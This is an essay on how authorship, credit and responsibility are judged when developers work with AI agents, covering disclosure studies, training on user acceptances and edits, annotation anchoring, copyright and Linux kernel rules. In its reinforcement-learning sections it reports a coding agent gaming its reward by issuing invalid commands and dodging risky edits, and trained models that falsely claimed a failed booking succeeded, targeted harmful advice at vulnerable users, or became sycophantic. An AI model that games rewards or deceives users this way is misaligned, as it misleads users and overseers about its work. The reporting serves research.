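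Nobody has shown that developers make the same mistakes about code, but the login session could easily resemble the worst case. If the agent proposes 30 days and the developer writes the help page telling customers how long they will stay signed in, the developer may sincerely remember choosing the number a few weeks later.

### Signing text that an AI wrote

People may also know that an AI wrote something and still put their own name on it. In a July 2022 experiment reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people each posted four postcards to a blog-style website about an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, and GPT-3 wrote the other three. They could edit up to 30 words of one GPT-3 postcard, they chose another from three drafts, and they had to accept the third unchanged.

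On average, participants felt that the three GPT-3 postcards belonged more to the AI than to them. But when they filled in the author's name, at most seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any one of them. Some considered it a tool that needed no credit. Others worried about how readers would react, and one wrote that "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

In December 2022, Draxler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 96 new people, who this time chose the authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3". About 74% credited the AI. The list probably explains much of the increase, because it reminded people that they could name an AI. But the experiments also differed in other ways; for example, nobody in the second one could edit the text.

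The same 96 people also posted a card they believed a human ghostwriter, Sasha, had written, and 82% credited Sasha. Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the human significantly more often than the AI, but the difference was only eight people, too small to produce the test result they give.

The second experiment confirms that some people leave the AI out even when the form makes it easy to include. It also shows how much people's answers can depend on how the question is asked. A company that asked developers "Who wrote this?" could get very different answers from one that gave them a list that included the agent.

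### Which contributions people think deserve credit

When people report how much they contributed, they may be describing what happened or judging how much credit each party deserves. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, studied judgments of credit among 155 employees of a large technology company. Each employee imagined writing a document at work with a partner and rated how much authorship credit the partner should get for various contributions. The partner was a colleague for about half the employees and an AI for the rest.

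The employees gave more credit for content than for form. They thought correcting spelling deserved little or no credit, adding new ideas deserved secondary authorship, and turning someone's notes into a coherent text deserved equal authorship. This makes the memory results more troubling, because people had particular trouble remembering where ideas came from, and they think ideas deserve more credit than corrections.

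For most contributions, the employees gave an AI less credit than a colleague who did the same thing. On average, they gave equal authorship to a colleague who wrote half of the text, but secondary authorship to an AI that did so. For new ideas, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Poor memory cannot explain the lower credit for AI, because the employees were judging imaginary cases in which they knew exactly what the partner had done.

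*Can ChatGPT be an author?* (published online in 2024) reports that human assistants seemed to deserve more authorship and responsibility than AI assistants that gave the same help. But the credit people gave the main author depended on how much help the author had received, not on whether it came from a person or an AI. The main author therefore did not gain the credit that the AI assistant was denied. These judgments differ from a Shapley division, in which the shares must add up to the total.

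Reminding people of what happened can change their answers, as it did when Kim and colleagues showed ten students an analysis of the students' own conversations. But two developers who agree about every event could still report different shares of credit if one thinks a tool deserves none.

### How developers describe their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide on agents' permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the permission questions.

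In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they paid attention at first, but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another had sometimes been too rushed to read the agent's work and only tested that it ran before shipping it.

The 47.7% of practitioners who say they read carefully is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's seeded-error test, in which 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If the same share of testers had read that prompt carefully, fewer than three in ten of those careful readers would have recognized the danger. The practitioners may be more careful than the testers, or they may overestimate how carefully they read. The 20.6% who admit to approving by default are more believable, because few people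 would falsely report a careless habit.

Many practitioners also set limits that apply even when they don't read each request closely. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it root access, which allows control of the whole computer. Some interviewees let the agent run freely but put particular commands, passwords or folders off-limits. A limit set beforehand is better evidence of intent than another click on "allow", because the person had to think of it without being asked.

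Such limits do not always work well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking people to approve each action or having a model review it. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision until the agent made a request. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

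Limits also show what a person has ruled out, but not what they want within those limits. One interviewee gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and changed the project's introductory page. These changes broke no limit, so only the interviewee could say they were unwanted. Few of these practitioners' limits would stop an agent from setting a 30-day session, either.

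Interviews can also reveal people's reasons for approving things, such as trust, fatigue or a deadline. But an interview months later is better evidence of a person's general habits than of what they were thinking when they approved a particular change.

### Statements written with the work

In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved a decades-old open problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, and their algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They described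 their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

This statement answers two of the four questions about contribution. The AI introduced the main ideas, and the researchers examined and endorsed the result. The statement is more credible than a later recollection because researchers writing one for a new paper can usually still check their conversations with the model, and three people had to agree on this one. They also gave up credit for the main ideas behind a major result, which people rarely do without a reason.

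The best evidence of who came up with the ideas would be the original conversation, including what the researchers asked and which of the model's attempts they rejected. If the model solved the problem again, that would show only that it could have found the ideas, not that it did so the first time. The algorithm's correctness is a separate matter, since anyone can check the proof without knowing who thought of it.

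Other papers divide the work in more detail. *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to develop the ideas and proofs in one section, and GPT-6 Astra with similar help on another and on some of the algorithms. A reader with access to the conversations could check these claims. By contrast, *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) lists four models used for "writing assistance" and adds that the researchers verified the content and take full responsibility. "Writing assistance" could cover anything from correcting commas to drafting whole sections, though the account may be complete.

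Even a specific statement may not show which ideas came from the person and which from the model. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that the ideas for two theorems were developed "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". In a discussion, a researcher may reject an approach, the model may propose another in response, and the researcher may see how to fix the new one. The researchers may then be unable to say whose idea the final version was.

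*CreditMap* tested how much different kinds of disclosure can reveal, using 250 questions about who did what in work by people and AI. Detailed records allowed correct answers to 94% of the questions, compared with 18% for CRediT, a standard list of author roles that many journals use, and 0% for a simple statement of whether anyone had used AI. The 0% is unsurprising, since the questions evidently asked for more than a yes or no. The low score for CRediT suggests that even honest authors who fill in a standard form leave out most of the information about who did what.

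A developer could write a similar statement when saving the login code: "The agent proposed 30 days. I considered seven and kept 30." The note would take a few seconds to write and would be better evidence than the developer's memory after a login is stolen. It would be much weaker evidence if the agent wrote it and the developer approved it unread.

### Reasons to hide or exaggerate the AI's part

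In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) discusses a study of Chinese newsrooms. Journalists widely used AI for drafting, summarizing and translation, but were often reluctant to tell colleagues because they feared seeming lazy or careless. Ye argues that hiding AI use is reasonable when people lose professional credit for disclosing it, even if they checked every fact and stand behind the article.

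When researchers have an incentive to hide AI use, their admissions are more credible, but their silence is weaker evidence that they didn't use it. Suppose the main idea came from an AI in 50 of 100 papers, and the researchers admit it in only ten. If nobody falsely credits an AI, all ten admissions are true. But the main idea also came from an AI in 40 of the other 90 papers, or 44%. Counting only the admissions would put the AI's share at 10% instead of 50%.

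People can also have an incentive to overstate the AI's part. An employee whose company rewards AI use may credit an agent with work they mostly did themselves, and a company that sells models benefits from stories about what its models can do alone. Even among the people who posted postcards, several wanted to credit the AI partly because doing so would improve AI's image or show how far it had come. An admission is therefore most convincing when the person loses something by making it.

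*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research in which programmers' willingness to disclose AI involvement varied with the tool's autonomy. Developers might therefore mention AI more or less often because their tools have changed, even if their honesty and the amount the AI contributes have not.

Automatic records don't depend on memory, but the same incentives can lead people to keep work out of them. Ye warns that workers who expect a log to count against them may switch to private tools or avoid logged systems. A developer worried about a high AI percentage could get the session length from a chatbot on their phone, and only the developer would know to correct the log.

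## Acceptances and edits as training data

Companies that make AI tools also train their next models on records of what people accept. If a developer keeps the 30-day session without noticing it, the training data may record a preference the developer never had.

### From a keypress to a reward

Many of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which software gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that high-reward actions become more likely. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor did this with Tab, the autocomplete model in its code editor:

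1. A developer types a character or moves the cursor, and the model either shows a suggestion or shows nothing.
2. The developer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignores it.
3. The software assigns a reward. In a simplified example, this is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model showed nothing.
4. Cursor updates the model and releases it to users, whose responses supply the next round of data. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

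If p is the probability that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Horvitz's formula for LookOut gives the same threshold if the benefit is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.25. But LookOut's benefit depended on whether the user wanted an appointment, while Cursor's reward depends on whether the user pressed a key. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

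The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If developers worked as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly stopped showing suggestions people would have ignored. That makes the tool less distracting but doesn't show that the accepted suggestions got better.

The software also needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. In an open-source version of this kind of training, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. If a developer read a suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepted it, it would still count as rejected.

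In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described a similar process for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' responses to the agent into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours. In a test with real users, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the project rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that survives is better evidence than a keypress, because the developer has had longer to find fault with it. But an edit that sets a 30-day session could survive for years because nobody looked at it.

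Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor started penalizing invalid commands, and changed the reward for edits after monitoring showed the problem.

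Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real people trying to get work done. This is reasonable for failures that users can see, but if everyone overlooks a wrong setting, the agent still gets its reward.

### A higher reward for the same suggestion

Suppose 100 developers ask an agent to add login. If asked beforehand, 40 would have chosen 30-day sessions and 60 something shorter. Two versions of the agent propose 30 days. Version A puts the proposal on its own line, and version B puts it in a long list of routine settings. Anyone who rejects the proposal sets the length they wanted.

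| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted 30 days and accept | 40 | 40 |
| Wanted a shorter session but accept | 20 | 54 |
| Reject 30 days and set their own length | 40 | 6 |
| Average reward (0.75 or −0.25 each) | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Developers who get the length they wanted | 80 | 46 |

Version B earns almost twice the reward for the same suggestion, although far fewer developers get what they wanted. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because if the model's presentation varies at random, training will favor whichever version people accept more often.

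The formula for surviving code in the section on everyday tools shows how strong the incentive is. If g is the share of developers who want the suggestion and m is the share of the others who accept it anyway, the average reward is g + (1 − g)m − 0.25. In version A, where g is 0.4 and m is one-third, raising g by ten percentage points would add 0.067 to the reward, and raising m by ten points would add 0.06. Getting people to accept more suggestions they don't want therefore raises the reward nearly as much as making suggestions that more people want.

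In practice, acceptance rates depend on more than a suggestion's quality. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) varied only the timing of an autocomplete tool's suggestions. Acceptance rose from 4.9% with no delay to 15.4% with a fixed delay and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to the developer. Some of the rise may reflect better suggestions, since the model has more to work with when the developer has typed more. The study had only nine active users, who tried the three settings one after another. Al Awad and colleagues also warn that people may accept poor code to edit later, or reject correct code because of its style.

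Whether developers accept a suggestion also depends on habit. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and built a program to predict which ones developers would accept. It was right 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. The two most important predictors were the share of earlier suggestions the developer had accepted and the version of the code editor, which the company said tended to correspond to the version of the model.

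### When training rewards pleasing the user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a more extreme case by training models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Because users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip.

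In another task, only some users rewarded harmful advice. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and treated the others normally. Average ratings could therefore look good while a few people received dangerous advice. Williams and colleagues say their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but they consider it plausible for at least some small groups of users.

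A related problem appeared in GPT-4o in April 2025, after OpenAI updated the model using, among other changes, an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, flattering people or agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check," according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

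In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze how small biases can grow during training. If a reward system trained on people's ratings scores agreement higher on average than disagreement, further training makes the model agree more often. They propose a penalty that cancels this advantage.

The effect can also spread from some users to all users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a model trained to satisfy a mixed group of users could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who were not, but it became more likely to endorse both. If coding agents learn in a similar way, developers who accept settings without checking them could affect what the agent proposes to developers who do check.

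### Preferences that the suggestion helped to form

Using acceptance as a reward assumes that the developer had a preference before seeing the suggestion and revealed it by accepting. In version B, 54 developers wanted a shorter session but accepted 30 days anyway. Other developers may have had no preference until they saw the number, or changed their minds because of it, as some people did in the essay experiments.

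*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Standard methods score every outcome with one fixed reward function, R. The paper instead uses a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their beliefs and preferences. The AI's actions can change θ, and the person may then judge the same outcome differently.

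In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first, so the first step earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further step earns +100. Over H steps, the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1),

which is positive whenever H is greater than 2. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore do best by converting him, although he would have objected beforehand.

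Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for such a system and find problems with all of them. Judging the system by the person's final preferences gives it a reason to change those preferences. Judging it by the initial ones can stop people from changing their minds for good reasons. A system that looks only one step ahead can still have an incentive to change preferences, since it may choose clickbait to get the immediate click. The most cautious goal allows only behavior that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, but sometimes the only such behavior is doing nothing.

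The same choice arises with the login session. Suppose a developer wants it to last 30 days, then switches to 24 hours after the agent explains why that would be safer. If we judge by the developer's original preference, the agent has made things worse. If we judge by the later preference, we would also have to approve of an agent that talked the developer out of 24 hours for a bad reason.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both at each step and in total. This would allow some learning and persuasion but rule out large or sudden changes. But to enforce the limits, a company would need to know what the person preferred before the system influenced them, and records of acceptances don't show this.

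### Learning from edits

An edit contains more information than an acceptance because it shows what the person wanted instead. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses each edit in up to three ways. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to produce text that needs less editing.

They tested the first two methods and combinations of them on emails and summaries, with language models playing the users. Some simulated users corrected everything they disliked, while others corrected only some of it each time. For summaries, imitating the thorough users' edits reduced the average editing cost from 0.95 to 0.54. Imitating the partial edits barely helped: the cost was 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the untrained model. This is probably because imitation treats everything the user left alone as wanted. Learning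 only that the edited version was better avoids this assumption, and it reduced the cost to 0.83.

The theory behind these methods also assumes that what users ultimately want doesn't depend on what the model showed them. If y is the model's text, y′ is another version and x is the request, the assumption is

q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x).

The left side compares how often users change y to y′ with how often they change y′ to y. The right side compares how likely an ideal model is to write each version. For example, if an ideal model would choose 7 days twice as often as 30 days, users should change 30 to 7 twice as often as they change 7 to 30.

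This can hold even if most people change nothing. If 10% of developers change 30 to seven and 5% change seven to 30, the ratio is still two. But if seeing 30 convinces some developers that it is normal, perhaps only 5% will change it. The ratio is then one, and the model learns that the two lengths are equally good. If the agent always proposes 30, there are no changes from seven to 30 to compare against.

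The amount of editing, like the amount of code, is a poor guide to importance. Training a model to minimize editing rewards it more for improving a long comment than for getting a two-digit session length right, even when the session length matters more.

Even a careful edit can still be influenced by the suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made numerical estimates first alone and then with an AI's advice. On average, their final answers moved about halfway from their own estimate toward the AI's (a weight of 0.51), whether or not the advice was an improvement. The developer in the earlier example, who would have chosen one day but typed 14 after seeing 30, shifted by a similar proportion, and a model trained on that edit would learn from the 14.

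### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on what people write after reading its answer. The model scores each token of its original answer twice, once as it first saw the conversation and once with the user's next message included. The signal for token yᵢ is

Aᵢ = log [p(yᵢ with the next message) / p(yᵢ without it)].

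Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. Training makes a token more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent gives "30" a probability of 0.6, and the developer replies, "Sign people out after a week." If that reply lowers the probability to 0.05, Aᵢ is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so the model becomes less likely to write "30" in similar situations.

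Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained some form of user feedback. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on both tests, but its score on difficult math and coding tasks fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

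This method works better than rewarding acceptance when people overlook something. If the developer's next message is about an unrelated task, the signal for every token is usually close to zero. Silence from a developer who never noticed the 30 days would therefore have little effect on training, whereas a reward for acceptance would count it as approval.

A follow-up message still records what someone wants after seeing the suggestion. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, their method maximizes the reward of the user interacting with the model, but the proof doesn't show how that user came to want something. They also warn that users could gradually steer a model toward unsafe behavior, because the method can't distinguish harmless from malicious feedback.

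### Human labels that follow the model

Researchers often train and test models on labels from human annotators, such as "this comment expresses distrust of vaccines." To save work, they may have a model suggest the labels and people review them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used an experiment with 410 annotators to test how this changes the labels.

The main test used 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, with 20 possible labels. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or as highlighted options, and others worked without them. The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed without seeing the suggestions, and 81–87% when they saw them.

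Schroeder and colleagues then measured GPT-4's accuracy against the human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. A second model, Llama, had its score rise from 0.44 to 0.79 when people reviewed its suggestions.

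The change could also affect conclusions about the speakers. People working alone found four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19. This moved data from the least common personal motivation to a tie for second.

Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since a model's suggestion can include something the reader missed. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the task was subjective and had no separate answer key. The annotators were paid crowdworkers, and experts might have disagreed with the model more often. People who saw suggestions generally felt more confident, so their confidence is little help in deciding which labels to trust.

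### Why reviewed labels are weak evidence for oversight

Labels that people chose after seeing a model's suggestions are weak evidence about whether that model was right. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in 100 labels, and reviewers accept 15 of them while keeping all the correct labels. Measured against the reviewed labels, the model appears 95% accurate, though its true accuracy is 80%. The mistakes the reviewers accepted looked plausible to them, and these are often the mistakes an overseer most needs to find.

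Adding reviewers helps less if they all see the same suggestion. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 38% when the labels were highlighted. Some of that agreement came from the model, which makes it a weaker sign of reliability than researchers normally take it to be. Checking one model with another has a similar weakness. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with people who had worked without suggestions.

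Automated oversight can also get wrong what a person wanted. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated approver had missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, mostly by misjudging what the user had consented to.

### Asking before showing

In blind labeling, people never see the model's answer. In answer-first labeling, they give their own answer before seeing the model's and may then change it. Either method records a judgment that the current suggestion could not have influenced. Answer-first labeling also shows whether the suggestion changed the person's mind.

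Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, used a version of this at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Before anyone considered the model's answers, annotators decided what short sentences revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless clear evidence contradicted it. The model helped find cases people had overlooked.

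The model still had some influence on the annotators, however. GPT-4o helped identify patterns for their guidelines, although experts reviewed the patterns first. The company also lacked the resources to relabel all of its roughly 195,000 sentences, so it focused on those where a model disagreed with the original labels. This is efficient, but it can miss mistakes that the model and the original annotators shared.

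Blind labeling can also take longer. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), most annotators labeled videos faster when a model had marked them first. But Schroeder and colleagues found that people with suggestions took no less time, perhaps partly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

For the login session, the agent could ask "How long should people stay signed in?" without mentioning a number. If the developer answers "seven days," sees the agent's reasons for 30 days and still chooses seven, the log contains good evidence of a preference. If the developer answers "I don't know" and then accepts 30, the company should not count that as a prior preference for 30.

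A company could ask a small random sample of developers which setting they want without showing them the suggested number, instead of asking about every setting. It could then compare their answers with the choices of developers who see the number, as in the login experiment imagined earlier. A sample of 100 would be enough to detect a gap as large as version B's, where 94% accept 30 days but only 40% wanted it. The company could then give acceptances of that setting less weight in training, though even the sampled developers' answers may reflect suggestions they remember from earlier sessions.

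## How rules and institutions assign responsibility

Institutions often have to decide who owns a work, or who is responsible for it, when nobody can establish exactly how it was made. One approach, used in US copyright law, is to divide the work and treat the human parts differently from the model's. Another, used by the Linux kernel project and scientific journals, is to hold one person responsible for all of it, regardless of who produced each part.

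### Which parts a person can own

US copyright protects only what a human author created. In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office published a report on how this applies to generative AI. According to the Office's summary, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright covers a model's output only where a human author determined enough of its expression. Expression means the particular words, pictures or code, not the ideas behind them.

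The report treats a person's contributions differently depending on their type:

- Prompts alone do not make the user an author of the output, however much thought went into them.
- If a person gives the model their own drawing or text, they keep the copyright in whatever remains perceptible in the output.
- Edits to the output earn copyright if they are creative enough, but only for what the person changed.
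- A creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material can also earn copyright, but this doesn't extend to the material itself.

To show why prompts are not enough, the Office had an image generator draw a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, coloring, pose or expression, so the model filled them in. It also added a human hand that didn't belong. The 30 days in the login example is like the cat's breed, because the request "add login" didn't specify it and the agent had to choose.

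The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author. It compared this to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over each one. The comparison is less convincing if the user changes the prompt in response to each picture and the pictures get steadily closer to what they had in mind. In a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), the Office limited its conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology", so tools that give users finer control could change that conclusion.

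### A comic book with AI pictures

The Office had already divided a work this way with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova. It registered the whole book in September 2022, without knowing that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. After learning this from Kashtanova's social media posts, it replaced the registration with a narrower one in February 2023.

| Part of the book | Who made it | Does Kashtanova have copyright in it? |
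|---|---|---|
| The text | Kashtanova | Yes |
| The selection and arrangement of text and pictures | Kashtanova | Yes |
| The individual pictures | Midjourney, from Kashtanova's prompts | No |
| Small changes to the heroine's lips in one picture | Kashtanova | No, because they were too minor |
| Photoshop changes to another picture | Kashtanova, though the Office could not tell how much had changed | Yes, if they were substantial |

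The last row shows how much this approach depends on evidence. The Office could state the rule for edits but could not apply it without seeing the picture before and after. Better records helped in a later case. A user of the software Invoke made *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by repeatedly choosing parts of an AI-generated picture and having the model redraw them. The Office first refused to register the image, but registered it in January 2025 after the company behind Invoke supplied a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces.

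Most applicants describe the division between human and AI work on the application form instead of sending a video. The Office, in guidance quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), tells applicants to claim the portions a human wrote, or to describe how the author selected and arranged the human and AI-generated content. The result therefore depends on applicants being honest and correctly remembering which ideas and passages were theirs.

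Courts have since confirmed that an author must be human, but they have not settled how much a human must contribute. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler listed no human author, the appeals court did not have to decide whether his contribution was enough to make him one. A suit by the artist Jason Allen raises that question more directly. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make a picture, which the Copyright Office refused to register unless he disclaimed the AI-generated parts.

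Copyright law would be little help with the login session, even with perfect records. It protects expression, such as how a programmer wrote the code, but not functional choices such as how long a session lasts, and many of the most important decisions in software are not expression. A developer would have no copyright in the number 30, whether they typed it after studying the risks for a week or never saw it.

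### One person signs for the whole patch

Thousands of people contribute changes, called patches, to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. Maintainers decide which patches to accept. Every patch must carry a "Signed-off-by" line naming a person who certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license.

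*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, prohibits AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line to a patch. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the license, add their own Signed-off-by line and take full responsibility for the patch, however much of it the model wrote.

For most of 2026, the kernel also asked contributors to label AI help. The original tag gave the name of the tool and the version of the model:

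`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`

In July, Christian Brauner, in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), shortened this to `Assisted-by: LLM`, arguing that the model's name was free advertising for its maker and gave reviewers little information. The next day, Jeff Layton proposed removing the tag entirely because not everyone was using it and it was unclear why the project wanted the information.

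Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected in the same mailing-list discussion that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. Another developer thought it at least let maintainers start a conversation about how someone had used a model. But Hildenbrand (2026) pointed out that he couldn't tell whether the author of an untagged patch had used a model, or how the author of a tagged patch had used one. The tag could mean that the model had found a spelling mistake or designed the whole patch.

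In October, about 30 leading Linux kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the tag disclosing AI use. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), the tag appeared on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, or about 10%. One maintainer at the meeting guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. Those contributors may not use a model for every patch, but even if models had helped with only 60% of the changes, more than half of the untagged ones would have been AI-assisted. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others didn't disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash.

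The decision did not end disclosure altogether. When Layton proposed removing the tag in July, Pinchart (2026) replied on the mailing list that a separate kernel document still included a request for contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the October proposal leaves that document unchanged. The developers in Prague suggested describing AI use in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. A cover letter has room to explain what the model did, which would address Hildenbrand's complaint. But it isn't part of the change's permanent description, so someone investigating a fault years later would have to find the original email.

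### Understanding the code and signing for it

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in October that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. This is stricter than requiring a signature, which doesn't show whether the developer understood the change. In the login example, a developer who signed the change without noticing the 30 days would be fully responsible for it under the kernel's rule, but would not have met Torvalds' standard.

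Maintainers can partly make up for this by reviewing the patch and asking questions. For example, Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays a report that Torvalds used Claude Code to speed up how the kernel handles many processors reading the same file. The agent wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a particular order. Few people understand the kernel better than Torvalds, so one knowledgeable person taking responsibility is evidently not enough to catch every fault.

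Relying on sign-offs can also make copyright harder to enforce. The kernel's license lets people use and change the code but relies on copyright to make them share the source if they distribute their version. In a dispute over one recent function, it could matter whether a human wrote it, and a sign-off would not settle that. LPAR, a personal blog, argues that without labels nobody will be able to tell which parts of the kernel humans wrote, and that US companies will therefore be able to ignore the license. This goes too far, because contributors still own the code they wrote, including decades of work from before these tools existed.

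### Authors and reviewers at journals and conferences

The journal *Nature* announced a similar rule for papers in January 2023. It said it would not accept a language model as an author, because authorship carries accountability and a model cannot be held to account. It also said that researchers who use one should disclose this in the methods section or another suitable place. Nature's publisher later exempted "AI assisted copy editing" for grammar, style and readability from disclosure, as long as the human authors answer for the final text.

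The exemption spares authors from reporting every corrected comma, but it depends on language edits leaving the content unchanged. Sometimes they change it, as when the model told to correct only a student's grammar reversed one of the student's reasons. Under Nature's rule, the authors would be responsible for such a change, although readers might never learn that a model had made it.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) punished some peer reviewers for using AI at all. Ye describes two sets of rules for reviewers. The strict set banned language models from reviewing, while the more permissive one allowed help with understanding a paper and polishing the review, but limited how much of the assessment reviewers could delegate. After concluding that many reviewers had broken the strict rules, ICML rejected hundreds of papers that those reviewers had submitted themselves.

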